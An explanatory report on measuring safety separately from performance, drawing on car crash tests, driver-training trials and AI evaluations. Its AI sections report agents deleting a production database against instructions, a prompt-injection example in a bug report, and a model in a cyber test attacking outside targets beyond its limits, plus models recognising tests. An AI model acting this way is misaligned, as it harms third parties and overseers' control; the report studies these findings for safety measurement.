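# Measuring safety separately from performance: engineering methods and their use for AI systems

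## What it means to measure safety separately from performance

Safety engineering tries to keep machines, buildings, medicines and software from harming people, their property or their surroundings. Much of the work is measurement, and engineers usually keep it separate from the measurement of performance, which is how well a thing does its intended job. For example, one team may time a new car to 60 miles an hour while another drives an identical car into a wall and reads the sensors in the dummies. The car may do well on one test and badly on the other, so a buyer has reason to want both results.

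Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) want to measure both the safety and the performance of their systems. They can measure performance in great detail, but they have had more trouble producing a safety measure that is not just another measure of performance. Engineers in older fields have found ways around similar problems, though some of their solutions depend on physical facts that have no counterpart in an AI system.

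### Hazard, exposure, severity and risk

The basic vocabulary is fairly settled. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A can of petrol on a garage shelf is a hazard even if nobody ever opens it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on exposure (how much opportunity there is for harm), how often something goes wrong, and whether people can then avoid or limit the harm.

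ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some risk. They therefore tell drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", which readers may take as a guarantee against all risk.

Road-safety researchers have turned these words into arithmetic. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, wrote the expected number of injured people as a product in which the units cancel:

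injured = exposure × (accidents ÷ exposure) × (injured ÷ accidents)

The same form fits any hazard:

**risk = exposure × chance of an event per unit of exposure × harm per event**

Sources define "risk" differently. Nilsson uses it for the middle term alone. So does Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, current European guidance on automated vehicles, which traces deaths and injuries to exposure, risk and consequence. From here on, this report follows the ISO/IEC usage, in which risk is the whole product.

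Nilsson complained that colleagues who used such figures calculated a rate and then left out the exposure behind it, which threw away information. A count of deaths alone also does little to show how to reduce them. A new railway line reduces exposure by taking cars off the road, a better junction prevents collisions, and a seat belt reduces the harm when a collision happens. Speed is harder to classify because it raises both the chance of a crash and the harm it causes.

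### A fast car that protects its driver

For cars, a convenient unit of exposure is the vehicle-year, one car registered for one year. Then:

deaths per vehicle-year = crashes per vehicle-year × deaths per crash

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, publishes driver death rates about every three years. Its *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026) gives an average of 37 driver deaths per million vehicle-years for 2023 models. The rate was 17 for midsize luxury SUVs, 75 for large sports cars, and 170 for the Kia Rio, a minicar.

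A rate of 75 can arise in more than one way. The right-hand column of the table below gives the IIHS rates, and the other two columns contain invented figures that show one possibility.

| | Crashes per million vehicle-years | Driver deaths per 1,000 crashes | Driver deaths per million vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vehicle | 37,000 | 1.0 | 37 |
| Large sports car | 100,000 | 0.75 | 75 |

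By these numbers, the driver of the sports car is a quarter less likely to die in any given crash but twice as likely to die in any given year. The car is fast and crashes often, but it protects its driver well. An engineer who saw only the yearly death rate might strengthen a body that is already strong. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blames powerful engines, marketing that attracts aggressive drivers, and above all the way people drive these cars. The institute's crash-test ratings exclude driver behavior because every car undergoes the same crash and the ratings measure only the harm.

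The choice of exposure matters as much as the split. IIHS adjusts its death rates for the age and sex of drivers but not for the miles they drive. If the sports car in the table did 5,000 miles a year and the average vehicle 12,000, the sports car would have 20 crashes per million miles and the average vehicle about 3. The sports car's crash rate is 2.7 times the average per year, but it would be 6.5 times the average per mile. The result also depends on whose harm is counted. Very large pickups have a low death rate for their own drivers, 24 per million vehicle-years, but the drivers of other vehicles die in crashes with them at a rate of 110.

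### Three meanings of "independent"

People who ask for a safety measure independent of performance may have any of three properties in mind, and switching between them causes much confusion.

*Independence by definition* means that the safety measure is a different quantity from performance. For example, an analyst can calculate deaths per crash without knowing the vehicle's top speed.

Safety and performance are *statistically independent* if, across a range of products, knowing one score does not help you guess the other. They are not independent in cars, though the relation is not simple. Drivers of sports cars die at about twice the average rate, but drivers of minicars, which are not usually bought for speed, die at four times the average rate, and drivers of luxury SUVs with large engines do very well. Price and who drives each model also affect these rates. IIHS suggests that cheaper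 models may attract newer drivers and people who drive more, and that luxury models can carry newer safety equipment. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to statistical independence. In that study, 20 AI models sorted records of other systems' behaviour into safe and unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly identified as harmless had a rank correlation of 0.07 with its score on hard science questions, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation.

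*Independence in design* means that an engineer can improve one property, such as safety, without changing another, such as performance. A seat belt reduces deaths per crash without lowering the car's top speed. A lower speed limit also reduces deaths, but it prevents owners of fast cars from using the speed they paid for. Independence in design therefore depends on the particular remedy as much as on how safety is measured.

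Engineers usually define safety measures independently of performance, and they can often design for the two independently. They seldom need the two to be statistically independent. A regulator who wants fewer deaths need not care that expensive cars are both fast and safe. Correlation becomes a concern when nobody can tell whether a score reflects safety or performance, which happens often with AI.

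### An agent with the database password

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, usually in a way it learned from data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web, to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Capability is what a system can do when it tries, while conduct is what it does when free to choose. AI papers call the tendency behind conduct propensity.

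A hypothetical agent that maintains a company's software reads bug reports, edits code, runs tests and installs the result on the company's servers. To do this, it has a password to the live database, so it could delete or leak customers' records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar real case, in which an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live production database although its instructions forbade it.

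The password is the hazard. Performance is the share of bug reports that the agent resolves. Suppose that the agent handles 2,000 tasks a month, that a quarter of them touch the live database, that one such task in 10,000 ends in a deletion, and that a deletion takes 40 hours to repair:

500 tasks × 1/10,000 × 40 hours = 2 hours lost per month

The company can reduce any of these numbers, but only the 1 in 10,000 depends on the agent itself. Having the agent work on a copy of the data for most tasks reduces the 500. Keeping hourly backups reduces the 40 hours, though backups don't help with a leak because nobody can recall a leaked record.

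Better performance can also raise the expected loss, even when the agent becomes safer per task. If the company trusts a better agent with five times as many tasks, the expected loss rises to 10 hours a month with no change in the agent's conduct. If the better agent also makes the mistake half as often, the loss is still 5 hours, more than twice the original figure.

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety as 1 minus the product of two numbers, the chance that the agent breaks a rule on a task and the average severity when it does. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks, always in a minor way, scores 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, always seriously. Most companies would prefer one of these agents to the other. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report the two numbers alongside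 the score. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability average so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster.

Many AI safety benchmarks use less of the formula than that. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* In 79%, the main or only result was a pass-fail rate, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Benchmarks usually leave out exposure too, and the paper's data show the effect. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an early Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. But in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.05% of queries fell under self-harm and 5.93% under sexual content. Multiplying failure rate by frequency gives one bad answer in about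 91,000 queries for self-harm and one in about 111 for sexual content, a ratio of roughly 800. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) These figures don't account for severity, and a single bad answer about self-harm may well be worse than one about sexual content.

### The shared-abilities problem

In a car, the parts that make it fast are mostly separate from the parts that protect the driver, so engineers can change or test the seat belt without involving the engine. Training an AI model produces one large set of numbers, the model's weights, and everything the model does, useful or harmful, comes from them. The model therefore has no separate safety part that engineers could change or test on its own.

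Suppose someone tells the maintenance agent to clear out the old tables. To do this well, it has to understand that "old" does not include a table from years ago that the billing system still reads. It has to foresee that deleting one table will empty three others linked to it. If a bug report contains a line telling it to send the customer list to an outside address, it has to recognise an attempted theft. Developers want these abilities because they make the agent useful, and the same abilities prevent accidents and theft. A test of whether the agent keeps the billing table therefore largely measures how well it understands software.

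The same abilities also serve harmful work. An agent that can tell which table a business cannot do without can also tell which one an attacker would most like to destroy. Yu and colleagues give the example of chemistry, where the capability that lets a model tutor a student also lets it help someone do harm. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory protocols that are useful for both benign and harmful experiments, and adds that a user can break a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Bengio and colleagues' definition of a safe AI system covers malicious misuse as well as malfunction, so under that definition more ability makes a system safer in one respect, because accidental deletions become less likely, and less safe in another, because deliberate ones do more damage.

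Wang and colleagues ran about 20 models from 2024 and 2025 once each, so the directions of their correlations are more reliable than the sizes. Models with more general knowledge tended to be better at telling unsafe records from harmless ones (a correlation of 0.71) and to complete more customer-service tasks (0.60), but they did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in staged scenarios (−0.44). For much the same reason, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, calls for separate tests of a system's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them.

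An AI safety metric is easy to define independently of performance, but its scores may still correlate with performance. The safety score of Rabanser and colleagues does not count completed tasks, yet when they tested 15 models, the most capable ones from each developer broke the fewest rules. Statistical independence is hard even to test for, because safety benchmarks, unlike capability benchmarks, do not rank models consistently with one another, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found.

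Independence in design is the most valuable property, and there is some encouraging evidence for it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, reports that safety training made agents substantially less vulnerable than general gains in capability would have predicted. But such training can also reduce performance. For example, an agent that avoids deleting a database by refusing every command that touches it also can't repair it.

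### Five decisions

Anyone who designs or evaluates a safety measure faces five decisions, ordered so that each one limits the options for the next.

1. What to measure. For the maintenance agent this could be what it is able to do to the database, what it does when left alone with it, or something outside the agent altogether, such as whether the backups work.
2. What to hold fixed. Crash testers fix the crash so that only the car varies. A tester of agents might put the same misleading bug report in front of every agent.
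3. How to count. Deletions per task, per command and per month can rank two agents differently. The designer also has to settle whether a deletion that a colleague stopped in time goes into the count, and whether useful work and harm may share a score.
4. How much evidence to ask for. If the agent deletes data on one task in 10,000, a trial of 500 tasks has a 95% chance of showing no deletions. An agent ten times worse would still come through the same trial clean about 61% of the time.
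5. How to check the result. The score may have measured only capability after all, or developers may have found a way to raise it that leaves the database in as much danger as before.

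## Decide between ability and conduct: evidence from skilled drivers

The first of the five decisions is what to measure. For anything that makes its own choices, the main options are ability (what it can do) and conduct (what it does), and road-safety researchers have argued about the two for decades. A driving examiner can test a person's skill in half an hour but learns little about how that person will choose to drive afterwards.

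In *Driver behavior*, a chapter of *Traffic Safety*, Evans (2004) defines "driver performance" as what a driver can do and "driver behavior" as what a driver does do. Reaction time and the ability to judge speed are part of performance, while the speed the driver chooses is behavior. The rest of this report uses "ability" and "conduct" for these two concepts, because "performance" already means how well a system does its job.

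### Drivers choose how hard the task is

The distinction matters because drivers set the difficulty of their own task. *Driver Behavior* (1991), a chapter of an earlier book by Evans, calls driving "self-paced", a term it takes from the researchers Näätänen and Summala. A driver who becomes more skilful can go on driving as before and be safer, or can use the skill to drive faster, overtake in smaller gaps or talk on the phone.

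The idea is older than the term. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), another chapter of that earlier book, quotes an argument from the late 1930s that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. The argument was that drivers soon learn they can stop in a shorter distance and then follow more closely, keeping the same ratio of stopping distance to clear road ahead. Evans thinks antilock brakes confirmed this. They did very well on test tracks, but on the road they did not improve safety, and cars with them rolled over much more often.

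A small increase in speed can cancel a gain in skill. On Swedish roads where the speed limit changed, Evans reports, crashes rose roughly with the square of the average speed and fatal crashes with its fourth power. If a course makes a driver 10% less likely to crash at any given speed, driving at 105 km/h instead of 100 returns the chance of a crash to about its original level, and driving at 103 km/h does the same for a fatal crash. The Swedish rule describes the average speed of traffic. Researchers who measured individual cars in Adelaide found that risk rose more steeply with speed. A car doing 80 km/h in a 60 zone had 30 times the risk of a crash that put someone in hospital as a car at the limit.

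Ability is also much easier to study than conduct. Researchers can measure ability in laboratories, in simulators and on test tracks, but none of these settings shows what people do in their everyday driving, so there is more solid data on ability. Designers of safety measures will be tempted to test ability for the same reason.

### Race drivers on public roads

Many people have assumed that highly skilled drivers are safe drivers. An editor of the magazine *Road & Track* wrote in 1972 that licensed racers were far safer than ordinary people. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) considered a "Master Driver's License", which would have given special privileges to drivers of proven skill.

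Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, tested whether skilled drivers are safer on public roads. They compared the road records of people who held national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America in Florida, New York and Texas with those of other drivers of the same age and sex. They counted crashes, speeding violations, other moving violations and non-moving violations in each state, which makes 12 comparisons. The race drivers did worse in all 12, mostly by a wide margin. Each driver appears in four of the comparisons, so this is weaker evidence than 12 separate studies would be. The race drivers also reported driving more miles, but this did not account for the whole difference.

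The study does not show that skill causes crashes. Race drivers may use their skill to drive more aggressively, or people who like risk may take up racing. Evans says the data can't show which explanation is right, though he thinks it improbable that the racers would have crashed even more without their training. People who became skilled drivers for other reasons can have quite different accident records. Lorenzen found that people who taught driving in California's public schools had fewer accidents on their records than the state's drivers in general, though the women among them had more than other women did. Presumably the job attracts careful people.

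A government that wants to know whether teaching people to race would make them safer has to separate the effect of the skill from the kind of person who acquires it. It doesn't need to do this to decide whether to issue a Master Driver's License, which only requires a test that picks out people who crash less. Holding a racing licence is not such a test, because the people who held one crashed more.

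### When chance decides who gets trained

People who volunteer for a driving course may differ from those who don't, and randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning drivers to training by chance. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2008), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 24 such trials with more than 300,000 licensed drivers. In the 15 trials that reported crashes, the risk for trained drivers was 0.98 times the risk for untrained drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.01. The interval is consistent with a reduction of about 4% at most. Traffic offences fell by about 4%, which Ker and colleagues suspect may be due to bias in the trials.

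The review is a weaker test of skill than you would expect from its size. Twenty of the trials tested remedial courses for drivers with bad records, and only four tested advanced courses for ordinary drivers. Some of the education consisted of a letter or manual sent by post. The trials were also of poor quality. Ker and colleagues did not count better driving skills as a success, because they could not be certain that better skills meant fewer crashes.

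Courses that fail to reduce crashes may also have failed to teach anything. For example, in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill* (1996), Gregersen randomly divided 53 learners in Stockholm into two groups and gave each a 30-minute session in a car rigged to slide as if on ice. One group practised braking and swerving until they were as good as possible. The other learned that their ability to brake and swerve in an emergency might be limited and unpredictable. A week later, the learners who had practised the manoeuvres rated their own skill higher than the others did, but a test found no difference in actual skill.

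In 1990 Finland added a compulsory skid course to driver training, which was close to running the same experiment on a whole country. Researchers mailed questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half of whom had qualified in 1989 without the course, and about three quarters replied. The course made no difference to accidents on slippery roads, for men or women. In a smaller survey, drivers who had taken it were more confident and less afraid of slippery roads. Because the course was compulsory, reckless people choosing to take it can't explain these results, but the results do rely on drivers reporting their own accidents.

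*How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, reports that compulsory skid courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either had no effect on crashes or made them more likely. SWOV's explanation is that the courses are too short to make the right reactions automatic but long enough to make drivers think they have mastered them. NHTSA reaches a similar view of American advanced courses for teenagers, though it notes that researchers have evaluated few of them. SWOV is more hopeful about courses that teach drivers their own limits. These may have helped company fleets and new drivers in Austria, who must return for further training six times, but the Austrian research was weak.

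The trials give a company little reason to expect much from sending its staff on a skid course. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if drivers did become more skilful, because most of the trials never established that any had.

### The DeKalb dispute

The best-known trial of driver training for beginners, in DeKalb County, Georgia, randomly assigned high-school students to training or to none. Researchers have re-analysed its results since they were published in 1983. According to Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, a 2011 re-analysis found 13.1% fewer crashes among trained students in the first six months, when new drivers crash most, but the benefit did not last to the one-year or two-year follow-up. Peck (1996), however, concluded in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education* that the training brought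 no safety benefit and increased teenage accidents because trained students got their licences sooner.

The readings are less contradictory than they sound, because one counts crashes per licensed driver and the other counts crashes per student. Suppose (the figures are invented) that untrained drivers have 10 crashes per 100 licence-holders in six months and trained drivers have 8.7. If 600 of 1,000 untrained students have a licence in that period, they have 60 crashes. If training raises the number with a licence to 720 of 1,000, they have about 63. Trained drivers have a lower crash rate, but the trained class has more crashes in total. The rate per driver matters to a parent whose child will drive anyway, while the total matters to a school board deciding whether to offer the course. Peck concludes that researchers must define their unit of analysis carefully.

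Roberts and Kwan (2001), in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, measured crash involvement per student. In DeKalb, 27.5% of trained students had at least one crash as a driver, against 26.7% of the others. In a second, smaller trial, the figures were 16% and 14.5%. Either difference could be due to chance, but neither favours the training.

A new trial may do better because it measures ability and conduct separately in the same people. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) describes DRIVER, a Pennsylvania study that randomly assigns learners aged 16 and 17 to three groups of 333. One group gets six hours behind the wheel with a professional, another gets about two hours of online training in spotting hazards, and a control group takes an online course on vehicle maintenance and seat belts. The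 researchers measure ability with the state driving test and a simulator. They measure conduct with a phone app that records hard braking per 100 miles, speeding and phone use once the learners are driving alone. If the training fails, they should be able to tell whether it did not teach the skill or taught it without changing how the learners drive. They began enrolling learners in August 2024 and expect to finish in December 2027, so there are no results yet.

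### Where ability does predict crashes

Evans wrote in 2004 that there was a "conspicuous absence of convincing evidence" linking tests of ability to crashes, except among old drivers. There is better evidence now, at least for beginners. Ohio has added a virtual driving test to its licensing process, and *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023) followed 16,914 drivers under 25 who took it. Drivers in the best class, with no issues on the test, had a crash risk 10% below average (confidence interval 6% to 13%). Drivers in the worst class had a risk 11% above average (1% to 22%). These differences held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and neighbourhood wealth.

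The worst drivers on this test were therefore about 23% more likely to crash than the best. That difference is real but not large, since drivers licensed at 18 had a crash risk 16% above average. The test may also partly reflect conduct, as the worst class is called "Major Issues with Dangerous Behavior". Walshe and colleagues found a similar link in Ohio's ordinary road test, where each extra failed attempt was associated with 8% more crashes in the first year.

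They also found that, after adjustment, Ohioans who got their licences at 16 had 19% fewer crashes in their first year than those who got them at 18. Professional training may explain the difference, since Ohio requires it only of applicants under 18. But the drivers weren't assigned at random, and the younger ones also had to practise for 50 hours and hold a learner's permit for at least six months. The data don't show which of these requirements helped, or whether 16-year-olds simply drove less.

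Ability matters much more clearly for people who drive to a timetable. In a study that ran from 1947 to 1973, Häkkinen found that tests of ability correlated strongly with the crash rates of bus and streetcar drivers in Helsinki, and that drivers with high crash rates continued to have them over long periods. Lim and Dewar found that bus drivers in Calgary who processed information better in laboratory tests had fewer crashes at work. McKenna, Duncan and Brown found no statistically significant effect among British bus drivers, though their result was in the same direction. *Driver Behavior* discusses all three studies and explains them by the nature of the job. The bus company sets the route and schedule, and arriving early is a mistake, so skilful drivers can use their skill only to drive more safely.

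### Who sets the difficulty

These findings suggest testing ability when someone else sets the difficulty of the task, and observing conduct when the system sets it. For example, a transit company can sensibly screen applicants with a test of attention, but a car insurer would do better to look at how its customers drive.

The rule rests on comparing different studies of different drivers, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which the same drivers followed a timetable one month and chose their own pace the next. Ability also still matters in a self-paced task, as the Ohio results show. A beginner may not know how to make the task easier, and then lack of skill is dangerous whatever the beginner intends. The rule is for deciding whether to trust evidence of ability or of conduct when only one is available or the two disagree.

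Most tasks for AI systems are a mixture. A model that sorts records into safe and unsafe takes them as they come, so a test of how accurately it sorts them is a fair test of its safety in that job. The maintenance agent from the previous section is closer to a driver. The company decides which bug the agent should fix, but the agent decides how to go about it, and some ways are more dangerous than others. Suppose that a more able agent makes the fatal mistake half as often but, because it is quicker, stops working on a copy and goes straight to the live data on 1,500 tasks a month instead of 500. The expected loss, 2 hours in the earlier example, becomes:

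1,500 tasks × 1/20,000 × 40 hours = 3 hours lost per month

A test of the agent's ability would show that it had become twice as safe. The company would see the extra hour only by looking at what the agent chose to do, which is easier than with drivers because the company can log every command.

### An AI model that answered correctly and acted otherwise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, makes much the same distinction as Evans. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* separates capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which look for misbehaviour. In July 2026, one of the institute's capability tests also produced evidence about conduct. The institute was testing how well Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, could break into a simulated computer network, and had left the model connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment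 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a stranger's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

The institute then replayed the case to find out why. The full account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to measure ability and conduct from the same starting point. The researchers took the summary the model had written of its work just before the harmful step and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools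 and no internet, or stopped it and asked about the target and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still went ahead with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction to the summary not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often took the action in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people.

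The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. Asking directly also contributes to the gap, because it raises the subject of harm, which may not come up otherwise. In the runs where models went ahead, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training. A company that chose among these models by asking them about right and wrong would have learned that they could recognise harm, but little about whether they would avoid it.

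To see how common the conduct was, the institute ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but they may not be equally safe, because their stated reasons for stopping differed. Opus 5.5's were mostly that the attack was harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, and in some runs it had already developed an attack. GPT-5.5's score may therefore be due in large part to lack of ability, and a more capable successor with the same inclinations could score much higher. Opus 5.5's score is also uncertain, because newer Anthropic models were more likely to recognise that they were being tested. The stated reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect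 what produced the behaviour.

Watching what a system does does not automatically separate its conduct from its ability. A driver whose car can't exceed 50 km/h has a clean record for speeding, but a tester would have to supply a faster car to find out whether the driver would speed. Similarly, testing whether an AI model would do harm requires making the harmful action easy and simulating its consequences. PropensityBench does this by giving models mock versions of dangerous tools.

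## Fix the accident and measure the harm: vehicle crash tests

The second of the five decisions is what to hold fixed. A driver's ability and conduct strongly affect whether a crash happens, but crash testers leave the driver out. They hold the crash fixed and measure crashworthiness, which is how well a vehicle protects people once a crash has begun. Crash avoidance, or keeping the crash from happening, is a separate property that engineers need different data to measure.

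### Forty miles an hour into a barrier

IIHS buys most of its test cars from dealers, as ordinary customers do. In its driver-side small overlap test, a car runs at 40 miles an hour into a rigid barrier that overlaps only the outer 25% of its front. The test imitates a car clipping a tree, a pole or the corner of another vehicle. This crash is hard to survive because the parts that crumple and absorb energy are mostly in the middle half of the front. The force at the corner goes straight into the wheel and suspension, and often drives the wheel back into the footwell.

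The crash has to be nearly identical every time, or the results will reflect differences between crashes as well as between vehicles. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2017) allows the speed to vary by 1 km/h either side of 64.4 km/h and the overlap by one percentage point.

A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat, and its sensors record 32 measurements. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2024) describes how engineers turn these into a rating. They sort the readings into four body regions and compare each with cutoffs, most of which they base on published thresholds for significant injury. For example, chest compression of up to 50 mm is good, up to 60 mm is acceptable, up to 75 mm is marginal, and anything more is poor. The worst reading in a region sets the rating for the whole region,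 so a good neck reading can't make up for a poor head reading.

Good readings from one dummy don't prove that a shorter driver, or one who sits closer to the wheel, would be unhurt. So the engineers also measure how far ten points around the driver move, because a collapsing cabin predicts injury well even when the dummy's readings are good. They put greasepaint on the dummy's head and legs to see what it touched, and they study high-speed film. In a 2012 test of a Lincoln MKZ, the dummy's head missed the front airbag entirely.

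Every car starts with a good rating and collects demerits for each component that falls short of good:

| Component | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck; chest (each) | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Structure; thigh and hip; restraints and dummy movement (each) | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Leg and foot | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A total of 0 to 3 demerits is good overall, 4 to 9 acceptable, 10 to 19 marginal, and 20 or more poor. A car with a marginal structure, an acceptable chest reading, and everything else good has 8 demerits and rates acceptable. A poor leg reading alone gives a car 4 demerits, so it also rates acceptable, but a poor head reading alone gives it 20 and a poor rating. Faults that pose a greater threat to life get more demerits. This avoids the problem with the agent safety score in the first section, where frequent minor violations and rare serious ones received equal scores.

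### What a fixed crash removes

Every car reaches the barrier at the same speed, so engine power doesn't affect the rating. Nobody is driving, so the usual driver's skill doesn't affect it. The brakes, tyres and headlights don't matter either. In the terms of the first section, the rating is independent of performance by definition.

Weight is harder to control for. A moving car's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so at 40 miles an hour a 1,200 kg car hits the barrier with about 190 kilojoules and a 2,400 kg car with about 380. Each car has to absorb its own energy, so the test is harder on the heavy one. On the road, crashes are usually harder on the lighter car. If those two cars meet head-on at 40 miles an hour each and lock together, the wreck moves off at about 13 miles an hour in the heavy car's direction, so the light car's velocity changes by about 53 miles an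 hour and the heavy car's by only 27.

IIHS warns buyers not to compare front ratings across weight classes, because good ratings on a minicar and a large SUV mean that each does well in a crash with a vehicle much like itself. Side ratings can be compared across classes, because in the side test the car stands still and a 4,200-pound barrier hits it at 37 miles an hour, carrying the same energy whatever the car weighs.

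The choice of which crash to test also favours some designs over others. The federal government's frontal test sends a car into a barrier across its full width at 35 miles an hour, which is demanding of seat belts and airbags. The IIHS offset tests are more demanding of the structure. The moving barrier in the federal side test dates from the early 1980s, when most vehicles were cars, and its front end is lower than the dummies' heads. The test therefore doesn't assess the risk of head injury from a tall SUV, so IIHS built a higher barrier.

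IIHS developed the small overlap test after studying people who died in cars with good ratings. According to its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), crashes at the front corner accounted for about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in the older, 40% overlap test. When the institute began the new test in 2012, about 10% of vehicles were rated good and 40% were rated poor.

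### Checking the ratings against deaths

Researchers can check crash ratings against deaths in real crashes. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-reported frontal crashes. It adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the type and weight of the vehicle, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% was not statistically significant. The test therefore separates good and acceptable cars from poor ones, but it is little help in choosing between good and acceptable.

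The 12% reduction probably understates how much the better design helps in small overlap crashes. Federal data don't identify these crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to count every frontal crash, including many in which the corner of the car hardly mattered. If corner crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the rating affected no others, a 12% reduction in deaths overall would mean a 48% reduction in deaths from corner crashes. Nobody has measured that figure directly, but other IIHS results also show a smaller effect when more types of crash are counted. Farmer's early study of the 40% overlap test compared similar vehicles that crashed into each other. In head-on crashes, the odds of a driver's death were 74% lower in the car rated good. Over all types of crash they were 34% lower, which was not statistically significant.

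Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated that design improvements made in response to the institute's front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024. They compared each year's deaths with the number that would have occurred if the share of cars with a good rating had stayed where it was when each test began.

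They first calculate effectiveness, *E*, which is 1 minus the death rate in good cars divided by the death rate in all other rated cars. Then:

lives saved = deaths × *E* × (good share now − good share at the start) ÷ (1 − *E* × good share now)

Suppose that 1,000 people die in a year, that *E* is 0.19 (their figure for people wearing seat belts, in the 40% overlap test), and that the share of good cars has risen from 0.3 to 0.9:

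1,000 × 0.19 × 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.19 × 0.9) = 114 ÷ 0.829 ≈ 138 lives

The 1,000 deaths already reflect the better cars, so the calculation divides them by 0.829 to get the number of deaths there would have been with no good cars, about 1,206. With 30% good cars there would have been 5.7% fewer than that, about 1,138, which is 138 more than actually occurred.

The result depends heavily on *E*, which Schumacher and colleagues calculate from deaths per registered vehicle, not deaths per crash. Their figure can therefore credit the cars with deaths that were avoided because careful people bought the better cars and crashed less. They found that people in lower-rated cars wore seat belts less often, and when they analysed belted and unbelted people separately, their estimate fell from 52,937 lives saved to 48,352. They did not adjust for age, sex or weight. For the small overlap test, they put *E*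 at 0.20 for belted people and 0.25 for unbelted people. Teoh and Monfort, who did adjust for those factors, found only 12%, even though they compared good-rated cars with poor-rated ones alone, which should give a larger difference than comparing them with all cars rated below good. In the worked example, an *E* of 0.12 would cut the lives saved from 138 to about 81.

The calculation also credits the tests with every improvement after the baseline year. Carmakers might have built some stronger cabins anyway, or in response to federal tests and standards. Schumacher and colleagues answer that the federal tests mostly came earlier and did not measure intrusion into the cabin. Their calculation also leaves out some benefits, such as improvements to cars the institute never rated. I would not treat 48,352 as precise to the last three digits, but the direction of the effect is well supported,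 since several studies using different methods have found that drivers of better-rated cars die less often.

### Deaths per registered vehicle

The driver death rates from the first section hold nothing constant, because they count deaths on real roads. In IIHS's figures for 2023 models, the average is 37 driver deaths per million vehicle-years, and the rates range from 0 for six models, four of them luxury SUVs, to 170 for the Kia Rio.

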